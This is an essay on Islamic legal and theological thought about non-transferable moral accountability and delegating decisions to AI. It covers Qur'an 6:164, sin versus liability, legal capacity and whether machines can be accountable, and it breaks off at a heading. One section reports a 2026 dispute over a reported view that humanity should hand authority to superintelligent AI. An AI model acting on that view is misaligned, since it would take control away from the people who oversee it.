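# Non-transferable moral accountability in Islamic thought and the case against delegating judgment to AI

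## The argument and the terms it uses

Islamic ethics starts from individual accountability. Muslims believe that God will judge each person after death on what that person did and intended, and that nobody else can take on that responsibility. Verse 6:164 of the Qur'an reads, in a common English translation, "no bearer of burdens will bear the burden of another". In the past few years, Muslim jurists and ethicists have had to work out what this belief implies for artificial intelligence, since software now screens loan applicants, reads medical scans, drives cars and answers questions about religious law. Many conclude that people may use AI as a tool but may not delegate moral decisions to it.

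### The argument in steps

The numbered form below is a reconstruction. Writers who hold the view usually give the conclusion and one or two of the steps.

1. Each person carries their own burden (*wizr*, the load of sin a person carries for their own acts before God), and no one can carry it for them.
2. Only an accountable person (*mukallaf*, someone whom God's commands address) can carry a burden at all.
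3. A machine is not an accountable person.
4. Therefore no one may hand a moral decision to a machine.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three. Together they show that the machine never bears the burden of a decision, but not that delegating the decision is wrong. Many Muslims rely on a phone app to tell them when each of the five daily prayers begins. A prayer before its time does not count, so they are relying on the app for a question of real religious weight, and they still answer for their own prayers. Yet hardly anyone thinks they sin by not going outside to look at the sun. One could even argue the opposite of step 4: if the burden always stays with the person, delegation cannot threaten that, and people may delegate as much as they like provided they accept the consequences.

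So the argument needs a further premise that makes the delegation itself wrong, and most of what follows is a search for one. Perhaps an act has moral worth only when the person who decides also intends it, or the law lets people entrust a task only to someone who can answer for it. Perhaps nobody can honestly answer for a decision they never examined. The problem might also be practical, in that people who pass decisions to machines may stop behaving as if they were answerable. These premises would require different safeguards. If answering for a decision requires examining it, a person has to look at every case, but if the problem is only practical, a named official who knows they will be blamed might be enough.

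### Sources and basic terms

Muslims believe the Qur'an is the word of God, revealed to Muhammad in the early seventh century. The hadith are reports of what Muhammad said and did, which early scholars vetted by checking the chain of people who had passed each one on. Jurists derive *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, from these two sources with the help of consensus and analogy. *Fiqh* covers both the rulings and the method of reaching them.

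Most jurists work within a school of law. Sunni Muslims have four (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and most Shi'i Muslims follow the Ja'fari school. The schools agree on much and differ on detail, and no supreme court chooses among them. A mufti gives a *fatwa*, a non-binding religious legal opinion, while a *qadi*, or judge, gives a ruling that binds the parties. Councils of jurists deliberate on new questions. One of the most prominent, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim-majority states, and discussed AI at a session in Doha in May 2025.

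The argument relies mainly on two terms. *Taklif* is the condition of being subject to God's commands and therefore accountable for obeying them. A *mukallaf* is someone in that condition, which among humans means a sane adult whom the message has reached, and not a toddler. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 papers that jurists from twenty countries wrote for the Doha session, describes two levels of a related idea, legal capacity (*ahliyya*). The lower level is fitness to hold rights and duties, which even a newborn has, since a newborn can inherit. The higher level is fitness to act with legal effect, which an adult uses when selling a house. Eight of the 33 papers deal mainly with capacity, and all eight deny that AI is a mukallaf. One of them still raises the possibility of a limited legal capacity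 for AI, so denying that AI is accountable does not require denying it any legal standing.

### Sin and liability

Jurists distinguish sin from liability, and step 1 concerns only sin, which is between the person and God. Ali, in an Arabic paper on sharia responsibility for designing, producing and using AI, adopts a definition of responsibility as the recompense God attaches to whatever an accountable person does, says or intends by choice. Liability (*daman*) is the duty to compensate for a loss. A court can enforce it, and it can exist without sin. Farhan (2025), in *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Jordan's fatwa department, quotes a rule of the Jordanian Civil Code that whoever harms another must pay for the damage "even if he lacks discernment".

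Sin and liability can combine in three ways, according to *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in North America. A guest who rolls over in his sleep and breaks his host's jar is liable for it but has not sinned. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses has sinned but owes no compensation. A vandal who smashes a window on purpose has sinned and must also pay.

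Only the sin is strictly non-transferable. A friend can pay off someone's debt. Farhan illustrates the difference with the deaths that US regulators have linked to self-driving systems, asking who owes the blood money and who owes the expiation. Blood money (*diya*) goes to the victim's family, and a manufacturer could pay it. Expiation (*kaffara*) is an act of atonement that someone who kills by mistake owes to God. Today it normally means fasting for two months without a break, which a company cannot do.

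Farhan also recounts a case in which an airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the court rejected this and made the airline pay. The ruling settled liability. The court did not need to consider the separate question of whether anyone at the airline had sinned, for instance by letting the chatbot serve customers while knowing that it invented discounts.

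### Five degrees of handing over

"Handing a decision to a machine" covers very different arrangements. It helps to separate five, by how much the person still does.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the person still does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieves | Finds existing information | Works out what it means and decides | A traveller looks up a jurist's published ruling on fasting during a journey |
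| 2. Recommends | Proposes or ranks options | Chooses among them | Hiring software ranks forty applicants, and a manager picks whom to interview |
| 3. Drafts | Writes out a decision with its reasons | Corrects it and signs | A head teacher has a chatbot write the letter suspending a pupil, then edits it |
| 4. Decides subject to approval | Reaches an outcome that waits for a signal | Confirms or blocks it | Bank software refuses a loan, and the refusal goes out when a clerk clicks "confirm" |
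| 5. Decides alone | Reaches an outcome that takes effect at once | Sets the system up and deals with the results | A driverless taxi chooses when to brake and when to pull out |

The boundaries between degrees are less clear in practice than in a table. A manager who reads only the top ten of forty names has let the software reject the other thirty, even if it was only meant to recommend. A clerk who confirms every refusal within two seconds has moved from the fourth degree to the fifth, although the software hasn't changed.

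Step 4 of the argument could therefore ban only the fifth degree or everything past the first, and Muslim writers disagree about where the limit lies, most clearly on fatwas. Alghifari, Artalim Zaim and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas*, report that growing numbers of Muslims consult AI systems about Islamic law and in effect treat them as muftis. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that software may pass on settled rulings, which "even a child can perform by reading from a book", and that scholars may use it to search and organise texts. They do not accept software applying general rules to a questioner's personal circumstances, and they want all analysis, reasoning and conclusions to come from human scholars. Read strictly, this permits only the first degree. As Ashaari and colleagues summarise it, one of the Doha papers treats an AI fatwa as invalid without human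 supervision, which seems to leave room for the fourth degree.

AbuTaleb and colleagues support a ban partly because they think the damage to religious authority and accuracy outweighs the gain in access. That reason could in principle weaken as the systems improve, but they give a second reason that would not. A scholar forms an intention, can explain how they reached a ruling, and answers for it personally before God and the community, whereas a model's output has no author who can do any of this. If a fatwa requires such an author, better accuracy would not make a model's output a fatwa. This is the closest their paper comes to the missing premise, though it applies to religious rulings and they do not extend it to every moral decision.

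### Who makes the argument, and on which texts

Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), two researchers in Pakistan, state the conclusion most plainly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, they write that moral agency, intention and accountability "cannot be delegated to machines" without undermining responsibility and human dignity. Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, hold that AI "cannot inherit moral authority". They open with Qur'an 2:183 and 49:13, two verses on *taqwa*, or God-consciousness, and with the hadith that actions are only by intentions. On the basis of these texts, a person's inner state matters more than who bears the burden.

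Others worry about how delegation affects people. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, warn that relying on algorithms makes people morally complacent, so that they abdicate their responsibilities to the system. This is the practical version of the missing premise, and evidence about how people behave could confirm or refute it. Albada (2025, in Arabic), in *The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System*, makes the narrower claim that people may never excuse themselves by pleading that technology is neutral or that the machine acted independently. That claim needs only the first three steps, and it forbids the excuse without forbidding delegation.

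AbuTaleb and colleagues base their discussion of liability on Qur'an 74:38, "Every soul is held in pledge for what it has earned", and on a hadith in which Muhammad tells his followers that each of them is a shepherd, responsible for a flock. The two texts describe somewhat different kinds of responsibility. The verse concerns what people earn by their own acts, whereas a shepherd answers for animals whose every step he does not choose. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the hadith to developers and executives, and it suits them well because it presents answering for many events one never individually decided as normal. Readers who start from the hadith will more easily accept that an official can answer for a whole system than readers who start from the verse.

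Verse 6:164 states step 1 more exactly than any of these texts and is the natural foundation for the argument. But it is unclear whether anyone has published a case about AI based on it. The writers who come closest lead with other passages, so the argument's proponents may not cite the verse.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has not endorsed step 4. Ashaari and colleagues found that all six Doha papers on responsibility reject any transfer of it from humans to technology, which amounts to the first three steps. The Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, declares AI permissible by default under six conditions, including a lawful purpose, the prevention of harm, and honesty and transparency in use. None of these conditions restricts which decisions people may delegate. The resolution quotes no verse and recommends studying whether AI could have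 legal personality.

### The dispute of November 2026

The same question divided the heads of the largest AI companies in late 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, gave a religious reason, citing the Book of Genesis, in which God gives dominion over the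 earth to human beings, "not to robots, not to agents".

Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, and Axios stood by its story. Amodei thought the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

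The executives were mostly arguing about who should be in charge and who would decide better. Step 3 of the Islamic argument does not depend on results, since a car that never crashed would still be unable to carry a burden. Amodei's distinction does not help with step 3 either, because nothing in steps 1 to 3 depends on the size of the decision. The driverless car is at the fifth degree, along with a machine that allocates a country's budget. Safety statistics still matter, though, because if the car would kill fewer people, someone who insists on driving has also made a choice and carries the burden of it. A premise strong enough to forbid the fifth degree outright would also forbid that person to take the safer car.

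## What "no soul bears another's burden" says, and its classical limits

The verb, subject and object of the Arabic clause in 6:164 share a single root, so it reads "no carrier (*wazira*) carries (*taziru*) the load (*wizr*) of another." *Wizr* first meant a heavy physical load. The clause appears in five places in the Qur'an, with a slightly different opening in 53:38.

| Verse | What surrounds the clause |
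|---|---|
| 6:164 | Muhammad is to ask whether he should seek any lord but God. Each soul earns only against itself, and God will settle people's disagreements when they return to him |
| 17:15 | Whoever follows guidance gains by it, and whoever strays loses by it. God punishes nobody until he has sent a messenger |
| 35:18 | A soul weighed down by its load calls for help, and even a close relative can carry none of it |
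| 39:7 | God does not need anyone's belief. He will tell people what they did, and he knows what is in their hearts |
| 53:38 | The rule already stood in the scriptures of Moses and Abraham. In the next verse, a person has only what they strove for |

Chapter 6 dates, by most accounts, from Muhammad's years in Mecca, when his followers were few and the leading families wanted them back in the old religion. According to his cousin Ibn Abbas, a rich Meccan named al-Walid ibn al-Mughira used to tell people to follow his path and he would carry their burdens. Verse 29:12 records the same offer from the disbelievers, "Follow our way, and we will carry your sins", and answers that they are lying and will carry none of them. (The next verse, like 16:25, adds that people who mislead others will carry extra loads besides their own, which matters for developers.)

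Al-Wahidi, an eleventh-century scholar who collected accounts of what prompted each revelation, tells a story about 53:33 in which al-Walid is the one who pays. He had begun to follow Muhammad, and when a pagan acquaintance reproached him, he said he was afraid of God's punishment. The acquaintance agreed to take the punishment in his place for a sum of money, and al-Walid paid part of it and then stopped. Whether or not either story is accurate, early Muslims evidently thought the clause was aimed at a promise to answer to God for somebody else.

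A promise to bear someone else's sin could mean that the sin goes into the promiser's record, or that it stays in the sinner's record while the promiser takes the punishment. Some commentators find an answer to each version in Qur'an 6:164. They reason that nobody can write a sin into another's record because each soul earns only against itself, and that nobody can serve another's punishment because no one bears another's burden.

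### Sin, punishment and ordinary dealings

Tsafrir notes in *Collective Liability in Islam* that Muslim commentators, including al-Tabari (d. 923), take "burden" in the verse to mean the burden of sin. Al-Razi (d. 1210) and al-Qurtubi (d. 1272) read it the same way. Al-Qurtubi also mentions a different occasion for the verse, the pre-Islamic custom of holding a man to account for the acts of his father, son or ally. He thought the clause probably concerned the afterlife, since in this world people do suffer for what others do, but he allowed that it might apply to earthly justice too.

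There is good evidence for the earthly reading. In a hadith that al-Qurtubi cites, Muhammad meets a man with his son, tells them that neither will answer for the other's offence, and recites the clause. According to Tsafrir, the major hadith collections often have a section headed with the question of whether a man should be punished for another's crime. So the verse has legal as well as religious force, and a court may not flog a man because his brother stole.

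The verse less clearly limits what one person may do on another's behalf. Al-Qurtubi records a closely related dispute. Al-Shafi'i, who founded one of the four Sunni schools, held that a man who sells someone else's goods without permission has made no valid sale, and jurists on his side cited "each soul earns only against itself" in support. Al-Qurtubi, whose own Maliki school let the sale stand if the owner later approved it, replied that the verse is about who receives reward and punishment, not the rules of worldly dealings. This is probably the nearest classical precedent for citing 6:164 against delegation, but even al-Shafi'i's side objected only to acting without permission.

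### The dead and their family's weeping

A hadith posed the hardest early test of the clause. Several of Muhammad's companions reported his teaching that the dead are punished because their family weeps for them. Taken at face value, this makes a person suffer for what others do after his death. When an assassin stabbed Umar, the second caliph, his friend Suhaib came in crying "Alas for the brother!", and Umar repeated the hadith to quiet him.

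Aisha, Muhammad's widow, rejected this and quoted the clause against it. Versions of her objection differ. In the one on the website Hadith Unlocked, she says that Umar's son was mistaken. Muhammad had passed a grave and remarked that the man in it was being punished while his family wept, so the weeping did not cause the punishment. In Talib Notes' *Sahih al-Bukhari 1288*, a hadith from the collection that Sunnis trust most, she says that Muhammad meant only unbelievers, whose punishment God increases because their relatives weep. She accuses no one of lying in either version, and in The House of Islam's *Sunan an-Nasa'i* she tells her listeners that the men who told them this were not liars, "but sometimes you mishear".

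Her two explanations do not fit the verse equally well. If the weeping and the punishment merely happened at the same time, no burden passes from one person to another. But if God adds to an unbeliever's punishment because his relatives weep, he is still suffering for other people's acts, and the verse contains no exception for unbelievers.

Later scholars mostly kept the hadith and looked for a reading that fits the verse. It was hard to dismiss as one man's error because Umar, Anas ibn Malik and al-Mughira all transmitted it, as the Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi points out in IslamOnline's *Would the Deceased Be Punished for His Family's Crying*. Al-Bukhari (d. 870) wrote in his chapter heading that the hadith applies when wailing was the dead person's own practice, and that otherwise Aisha is right. He supported this with the hadith of the shepherd who answers for his flock. Al-Nawawi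 (d. 1277) reported the majority view that it concerns people who left instructions for loud wailing at their funerals, as some pre-Islamic Arabs did. Al-Tabari thought the dead person suffers distress at the wailing but is not being penalized.

On al-Nawawi's reading, the dead man answers for having instructed his mourners to wail. They still bear the full burden of their own wailing, but he is responsible for an act he never sees and can no longer stop, because he instructed it. Someone who configures software and leaves it running is in a similar position.

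### Relatives who pay for a killing

When a man kills by accident, his *'aqila* pays the blood money. The *'aqila* is a group of men, originally a clan, who are jointly liable for one another. It came from the custom of Arab tribes, which had no state to protect them, so a man's safety depended largely on his group. Tsafrir considers it the legal institution that conflicts most bluntly with individual responsibility.

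Al-Nafrawi, an Egyptian Maliki who died in 1713, quoted 6:164 and admitted that the practice goes against the general rule, but he accepted it because Muhammad had confirmed it. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085) wrote that jurists unanimously considered it a departure from the rule that the offender pays.

Jurists narrowed the conflict by limiting what the group has to cover. *The ‘Āqila’s Liability for Homicide Restricted and Justified* (Tsafrir, 2019), a chapter of the same book, describes how they confined the group's liability to accidental killing and left an intentional killer to face the consequences alone. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy kept this limit in a 2005 resolution, *Aqilah and its Contemporary Applications in the Payment of Diya*, which also excludes sums that a killer agrees to in a settlement or owes because he confessed. Jurists usually explain the exclusion of confessions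 by saying that a man's admission binds only himself, so it cannot put his relatives in debt.

They also argued that the contradiction was only apparent, and they gave different reasons:

- Al-Jassas (d. 981), a Hanafi, said that the relatives are helping the killer out and do not take on his offence. He compared their payment to the alms that the rich owe the poor, which the rich owe without having done anything wrong.
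- Al-Razi reports that some early jurists refused to make relatives pay, precisely because of the clause. The answer he gives is that an accidental killer is not to blame, so there is no blame to pass on. God places a new duty on the relatives directly.
- Al-Kasani (d. 1191), another Hanafi, thought that the relatives should have kept a closer watch on the man. They pay for their own lapse.

Al-Kasani differs from al-Jassas and al-Razi in his reasoning, because he finds a fault in the relatives and they say there is none. But all three deny that the killer's sin transfers to anyone else.

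The relatives take over a financial cost. Al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi jurist whom Tsafrir quotes, bases the blood money on the victim's right and the expiation on God's right. The victim's family can therefore waive the money but not the expiation.

The group has no right to recover the money from the killer, so the cost passes from him to them. Where no clan exists, the Fiqh Academy allows Islamic insurance, professional associations and employees' funds to pay, and it asks governments to let the public treasury pay as a last resort. So the party that bears the cost of a harm does not have to be an accountable person.

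### Pilgrimage for someone else

During Muhammad's last pilgrimage, a woman of the tribe of Khath'am told him that her father had become obliged to make the pilgrimage when he was too old to sit on a camel. She asked whether she could perform it for him, and Muhammad said yes. In a similar hadith, he compares a dead mother's unfulfilled vow of pilgrimage to a debt that her daughter would pay.

Here the daughter makes the pilgrimage in her father's place, and his duty counts as done. Jurists disagree about how far such substitution goes, and Malik in particular was reluctant to allow it for the living. But the father has no guilt to pass on, because he did no wrong by staying at home. A healthy man who can afford the journey but neglects to make it has sinned, and sending his daughter would not clear him.

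Verse 53:39 is more awkward, because it says a person has only what they strove for. On a strict reading, the father should get nothing from his daughter's journey. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, answered that the verse defines what a person owns and leaves others free to give away what is theirs. In the same way, a labourer is entitled only to his own wages, but his sister can give him hers.

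### Intercession and the bankrupt man

Most Muslims believe that Muhammad will intercede for sinners on the Day of Judgment. In a well-known hadith he says that his intercession is for those of his community who committed grave sins. The Qur'an allows intercession only with God's permission (2:255). The Mu'tazila, a rationalist school of theology, thought that sparing unrepentant sinners would make God's threats untrue, so they limited intercession to raising the rank of people already saved.

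Sunni theologians accept that sinners benefit from intercession, and the verse does not contradict this. An intercessor asks God to forgive the sinner but does not take over the sin or serve the punishment. If God agrees, he pardons the sinner. Al-Walid's offer would have required no pardon, because he proposed to carry the burden himself.

A hadith in Muslim's collection is much harder to reconcile with this principle. Muhammad describes a man who arrives at the Judgment with plenty of prayers and fasts, but who has insulted some people, taken others' property and beaten others. God gives his good deeds to his victims, and when these run out, he takes some of the victims' sins and throws them onto the man. Sins do seem to pass from one person to another here. Al-Nawawi cites an earlier commentator, al-Mazari, who answers that the man is being punished for his own wrongs. He owed his victims,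 and once his good deeds ran out, God collected the debt by giving him their sins. That is a reasonable defence, though it means that "no one bears another's burden" has to be understood as "no one bears another's burden without having earned it". An innocent person still cannot be given somebody else's sin, and no sinner can arrange to transfer his own sins to someone else.

### Trials that strike the innocent

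Verse 8:25 warns believers about a trial that will not strike only the wrongdoers among them. In a hadith, Zaynab, one of Muhammad's wives, asks him whether they could perish even with righteous people among them, and he says yes, if wickedness spreads. Al-Qurtubi cites 8:25 in his commentary on 6:164 as evidence that people can suffer in this world for what others have done.

Some scholars attribute some fault to those who suffer. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, reported Muhammad's warning that when people see a wrongdoer and do not stop him, God may soon punish them all. In that case the bystanders answer for their own silence. This does not explain the suffering of small children or of people who did object. For them, the usual answer is that suffering is not always punishment. Aisha transmits a hadith in which the earth swallows an army that sets out to attack the Kaaba, including people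 who were only there to trade. They all die together, but God then raises each of them according to their intentions.

### What is left of the case against AI

In these cases, cost, work, benefit and suffering all pass from one person to another, but guilt does not pass to anyone who has done nothing to deserve it. The verse alone therefore gives no reason to keep a task from a machine, though it does give a reason to reject certain claims about what happens to the guilt afterwards.

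Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest scans, and a patient dies because the software missed a tumour. Verse 6:164 does not forbid handing over that task. An insurer may pay the family, and the *'aqila* shows that such costs can pass even to people who did nothing. But if the radiologist knew that the software often missed tumours of that kind and relied on it anyway, her guilt stays with her, whatever the contract says. A software company that promises to cover the hospital's losses is offering to do what an *'aqila* does. If its salesman tells the radiologist that she need not worry about her conscience because the company takes full responsibility, he is making something close to al-Walid's offer.

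Defenders of the argument could point out that in the pilgrimage case the work passed to an accountable person, since the daughter could form an intention and answered to God for how she carried it out. None of the cases above involves handing religious work to a thing, so the exceptions do not show that people may delegate to machines. But the lack of a precedent is not a prohibition, so a ban would need another basis, such as the rules on who can act as an agent.

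### Tasks that consist in carrying the burden

The best reply is that guilt and work cannot be cleanly separated for some tasks, because doing the task means taking on a burden. Repentance is the clearest example, since a man who breaks a fence can pay someone to repair it but has to do the repenting himself. Similarly, a killer who is able to fast in expiation has not atoned if a friend fasts in his place.

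Testimony is a more useful example, because it also produces something that other people rely on. A witness who swears before a judge that she saw a theft exposes herself to God's judgment if she is lying. A camera may supply better evidence, and a court may be right to prefer it, but nobody swears to anything by installing a camera. AbuTaleb and colleagues take a similar view of fatwas, insisting that a scholar must answer for each one personally. If part of making some moral decisions is also undertaking to answer for them, a person who lets a machine make such a decision has left that part undone, however good the result.

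This would supply the missing premise for a certain class of decisions, but 6:164 contributes little to the argument. The verse does not prevent a ruler from appointing a judge to decide cases, because the judge bears his own burden for each verdict, not the ruler's. On this view, a machine cannot replace the judge because, by steps 2 and 3 of the argument, it cannot bear any burden.

The reply also covers fewer decisions than the slogan suggests. Sentencing a defendant plausibly requires someone to take responsibility for the sentence, but braking for a pedestrian or sorting a thousand scans by urgency does not. People who accept the reply could still disagree about decisions in between, such as refusing a loan or ending a patient's treatment.

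Even where the reply holds, it does not settle how closely the person must look. A witness must have seen the theft, and swearing to something she did not see is itself a sin. But someone who guarantees a friend's debt takes on a real obligation without knowing how the friend will spend the money. If deciding is like testifying, a judge who signs a sentence drafted by software must have examined the case himself. If it is more like guaranteeing a debt, he could honestly answer for sentences he never read, provided he had good grounds to trust the software.

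## Whether a machine can be accountable in Islamic law

Step 3 of the argument, that a machine is not an accountable person, is the least controversial. Muslim writers on AI accept it almost unanimously, but they give two different reasons, often in the same paragraph. The first is that machines lack something accountability requires, such as understanding or free will. The second is that God addressed his commands to certain creatures, and machines are not among them. Both reasons exclude a present-day chatbot, but only the second would exclude a machine that really did understand and choose.

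### The four conditions

Jurists generally require four things of an accountable human being: reason, maturity, having received the message, and being able to comply.

The requirements of reason and maturity rest mainly on a hadith that Aisha and Ali both transmit, "The pen is lifted from three": a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up and an insane person until he recovers his reason. The pen records people's deeds for the Judgment. In Abu Dawud's collection, the caliph Umar orders an insane woman stoned for adultery. Ali has her taken back and asks Umar whether he remembers the hadith, and Umar lets her go. Maturity normally means puberty. Where the physical signs do not appear, most jurists set the age at fifteen, though Abu Hanifa set it later.

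The third condition comes from verse 17:15, in which God punishes nobody until he has sent a messenger. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), a Shafi'i jurist and Ash'ari theologian, expected God to excuse distant peoples who had heard of Muhammad only as a liar who claimed to be a prophet. The condition of ability comes from verse 2:286, in which God does not burden a soul beyond its capacity (the Arabic verb for "burden" shares its root with *taklif*). A man too ill to stand may therefore pray sitting down.

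Al-Ghazali also explained why understanding matters. The purpose of a command is obedience, which means doing something because one was told to, and nobody can do that without understanding the command. So it makes no sense to command a stone, an animal, a lunatic or an infant. This is probably the best classical argument for step 3. A large language model has the Qur'an in its training data and can explain most of its verses, so in a thin sense it has received the message. But to be accountable by al-Ghazali's test, it would also have to understand a verse as a command to itself.

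### The two levels of legal capacity

The lifted pen concerns sin and does not cancel debts, so the sleeping guest who breaks his host's jar still has to pay for it. Al-Ghazali considered the objection that children owe compensation for what they break, and alms on what they own, although God has not yet addressed them. He answered that the command to pay applies to the guardian during childhood and to the child after puberty. He thought a child can have debts because a human being has the potential for reason. An animal has reason neither in fact nor in potential, so it cannot owe anything.

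Newborns therefore have only the lower level of legal capacity, and sane adults have both. Hanafi jurists placed a stage between them for a child of about seven who understands buying and selling. Such a child can accept a gift without permission but cannot give property away even with it. A sale by the child is valid if the guardian approves it. Al-Shafi'i rejected a child's sale altogether. On the Hanafi view, someone can act with legal effect before becoming accountable, so a machine could be given some capacity in commerce without being called accountable.

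The Doha session of May 2025 considered capacity separately from AI, in a resolution on mental illness. According to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), Resolution 261 ties the higher level of capacity to the ability to understand "the address", meaning God's commands, and to act on it. An illness can remove a person's capacity, reduce it or leave it intact, depending on how far it affects understanding, discernment and control. Psychiatrists assess this, and a court decides.

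A sufficiently advanced machine might meet these criteria, since they concern what someone can do. But the resolution is about people, and it presumes that a mentally ill adult is fully accountable until a competent authority shows otherwise, a presumption nobody extends to software.

### Jinn, sheep and mountains

Classical scholars held that both humans and jinn are accountable. Modern writers often say that only humans can be. Ashaari and colleagues, for instance, describe taklif as basically limited to human beings. Jinn are invisible beings whom, according to the Qur'an, God created from fire. In verse 51:56, God says that he created jinn and humans to worship him. In chapter 72, a group of jinn hears the Qur'an and believes, and they say that some jinn are righteous and others are not.

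Ibn Muflih, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, reported a consensus that jinn are accountable and that unbelievers among them go to hell. Scholars disagreed about the details. Abu Hanifa reportedly thought that a believing jinn's reward is simply to escape the fire, while most scholars expected believing jinn to enter paradise. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) thought that jinn also have commands and prohibitions, but that their duties must differ from ours because their nature does.

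So accountability requires neither a human body nor human parents, and "machines are not human" is not a sufficient argument for step 3. But the example of the jinn gives little further support for machine accountability, because jinn meet both possible requirements. They have reason and choice, and the Qur'an addresses them directly.

Animals are a more doubtful exception. In a hadith in Muslim's collection, God settles every claim on the Day of Judgment, even a hornless sheep's claim against a horned one. Al-Nawawi commented that sheep have no taklif, so this cannot be the retribution that accountable beings face, and he called it a retaliation of like for like. Some other scholars read the hadith as a vivid way of saying that God's justice will overlook nothing. Either way, a creature can appear at the Judgment, and even lose a claim there, without having sinned.

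In verse 33:72, God offers "the Trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and human beings then take it on. Many early commentators understood the Trust as religious duties. Read literally, the verse means that God offered taklif (religious obligation) to the mountains even though they are made of rock. Al-Zamakhshari (d. 1144), a Mu'tazili, preferred to read the scene as a figure of speech for the weight of these duties.

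### Missing capacities or a missing address

On the capacity view, machines are not accountable because they lack understanding and choice. If this is right, Step 3 is a claim about present technology that engineers might one day make false. A machine with understanding and choice would carry its own burden for what it did. Entrusting a decision to it would be more like appointing a human deputy than using a tool, and the case against delegation would have to start again from what Islamic law expects of deputies.

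On the address view, machines are not accountable because God has not addressed them. The work of al-Bazdawi (d. 1089), a Hanafi, can be used to support this view. He traced the *dhimma*, the notional account that holds a person's debts and duties, to a covenant in verse 7:172, where God brings forth the descendants of Adam and they testify that he is their Lord. Machines do not descend from Adam, so the covenant does not include them, and no later revelation could, since Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet. On this view, no improvement in a machine could make it accountable, and step 3 would hold permanently.

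The drawback of this permanence is that the address view does not depend on any defect in machines, so a defender of the ban who relies on it cannot argue that machines judge badly or fail to understand what they are doing. The view would exclude even a machine that understood moral questions better than any scholar, but by itself it would not explain why such a machine should not decide them.

The address view may also be open to challenge. In 6:19 Muhammad says that he received the Qur'an to warn his listeners "and whomever it reaches". Commentators usually apply this to later generations and foreign peoples. The Arabic pronoun translated as "whomever" normally refers to beings with reason, so someone who believed that a future machine could reason might argue that the verse includes it. But this would be only an inference, whereas explicit verses include the jinn.

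### How theologians explain human action

The two views differ on a classical case, that of a sane adult who grows up alone on a remote mountain and never hears of any prophet. This person has every capacity but has received no divine address.

The Mu'tazila held that reason can discover basic duties, such as gratitude to one's creator and avoiding injustice, so the person on the mountain is accountable for those. Some of them took the "messenger" of 17:15 to include reason itself. Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025), whose works are the fullest surviving source for the school, argued that God would do wrong by giving a creature reason, power and temptation without also giving it obligations. If he is right, it would be hard to deny taklif to a machine that had all three.

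The Ash'aris, who became one of the main Sunni schools of theology, held that nothing is obligatory until God commands it, so in their view the person on the mountain has no duties yet. A thinking machine would be in a similar position, but a missionary could bring the message to the person, while it is unclear what would count as bringing it to a machine for which it was never meant.

The schools reverse their positions on another common argument, that a machine cannot be accountable because its behaviour comes from its programmers. In Mu'tazili theology, people produce their own acts through a power that God has given them, and the further effects of those acts can also belong to them. When an archer's arrow kills someone, the killing is the archer's act, even if he dies while the arrow is in the air. A program's output could belong to the programmer in the same way. To be accountable,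 a machine would need a power of its own, and Abd al-Jabbar's branch of the school thought that power requires life and a suitable bodily structure.

The programming argument is harder for an Ash'ari to use. Ash'aris hold that God creates every human act, and that the person only "acquires" it (*kasb*) through a power that God creates along with the act and that produces nothing itself. People are still accountable, and Ash'aris point to the difference everyone notices between a tremor and a deliberate movement of the hand. If an act can originate entirely outside the agent and still count as the agent's, being programmed does not by itself disqualify a machine. Ash'aris also held that God could create life and knowledge in a single atom, without any bodily structure, so they have little reason to think a conscious machine impossible. They would still ask whether God had commanded it to do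 anything.

The Ash'ari position leads towards the address view, though not exclusively. Al-Ghazali, himself an Ash'ari, thought that commanding a stone made no sense, so he considered understanding necessary but not enough. The Mu'tazili position leads to the capacity view, with a demanding list of capacities. The Mu'tazila no longer exist as a separate school, but Twelver Shi'i theologians agree with them that reason can recognise good and evil. Maturidis, the other large Sunni school, commonly hold that reason alone obliges people to acknowledge a creator.

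Recent work from Iran addresses the prior question of whether a thinking machine is possible. *The Feasibility and Challenges of Achieving Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Rezaee, Saatchi and colleagues, 2025) examines Qur'anic arguments against "strong" AI, meaning machines with consciousness and feeling. One argument is that building such a machine claims God's power to create. The paper replies that only creation out of nothing belongs to God alone, while engineers rearrange materials that he made. It also quotes 5:110, in which Jesus shapes a bird from clay and it comes alive with God's permission. Another argument is that strong AI alters God's creation, which Satan urges people to do in 4:119. The paper responds by citing early commentators who took "God's creation" in that verse to mean God's religion.

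They find no inherent conflict between strong AI and the Qur'an. This removes one obstacle to the capacity view, since a conscious machine would not be theologically impossible. But it does not make such a machine accountable, just as the clay bird was not accountable.

### The Doha papers

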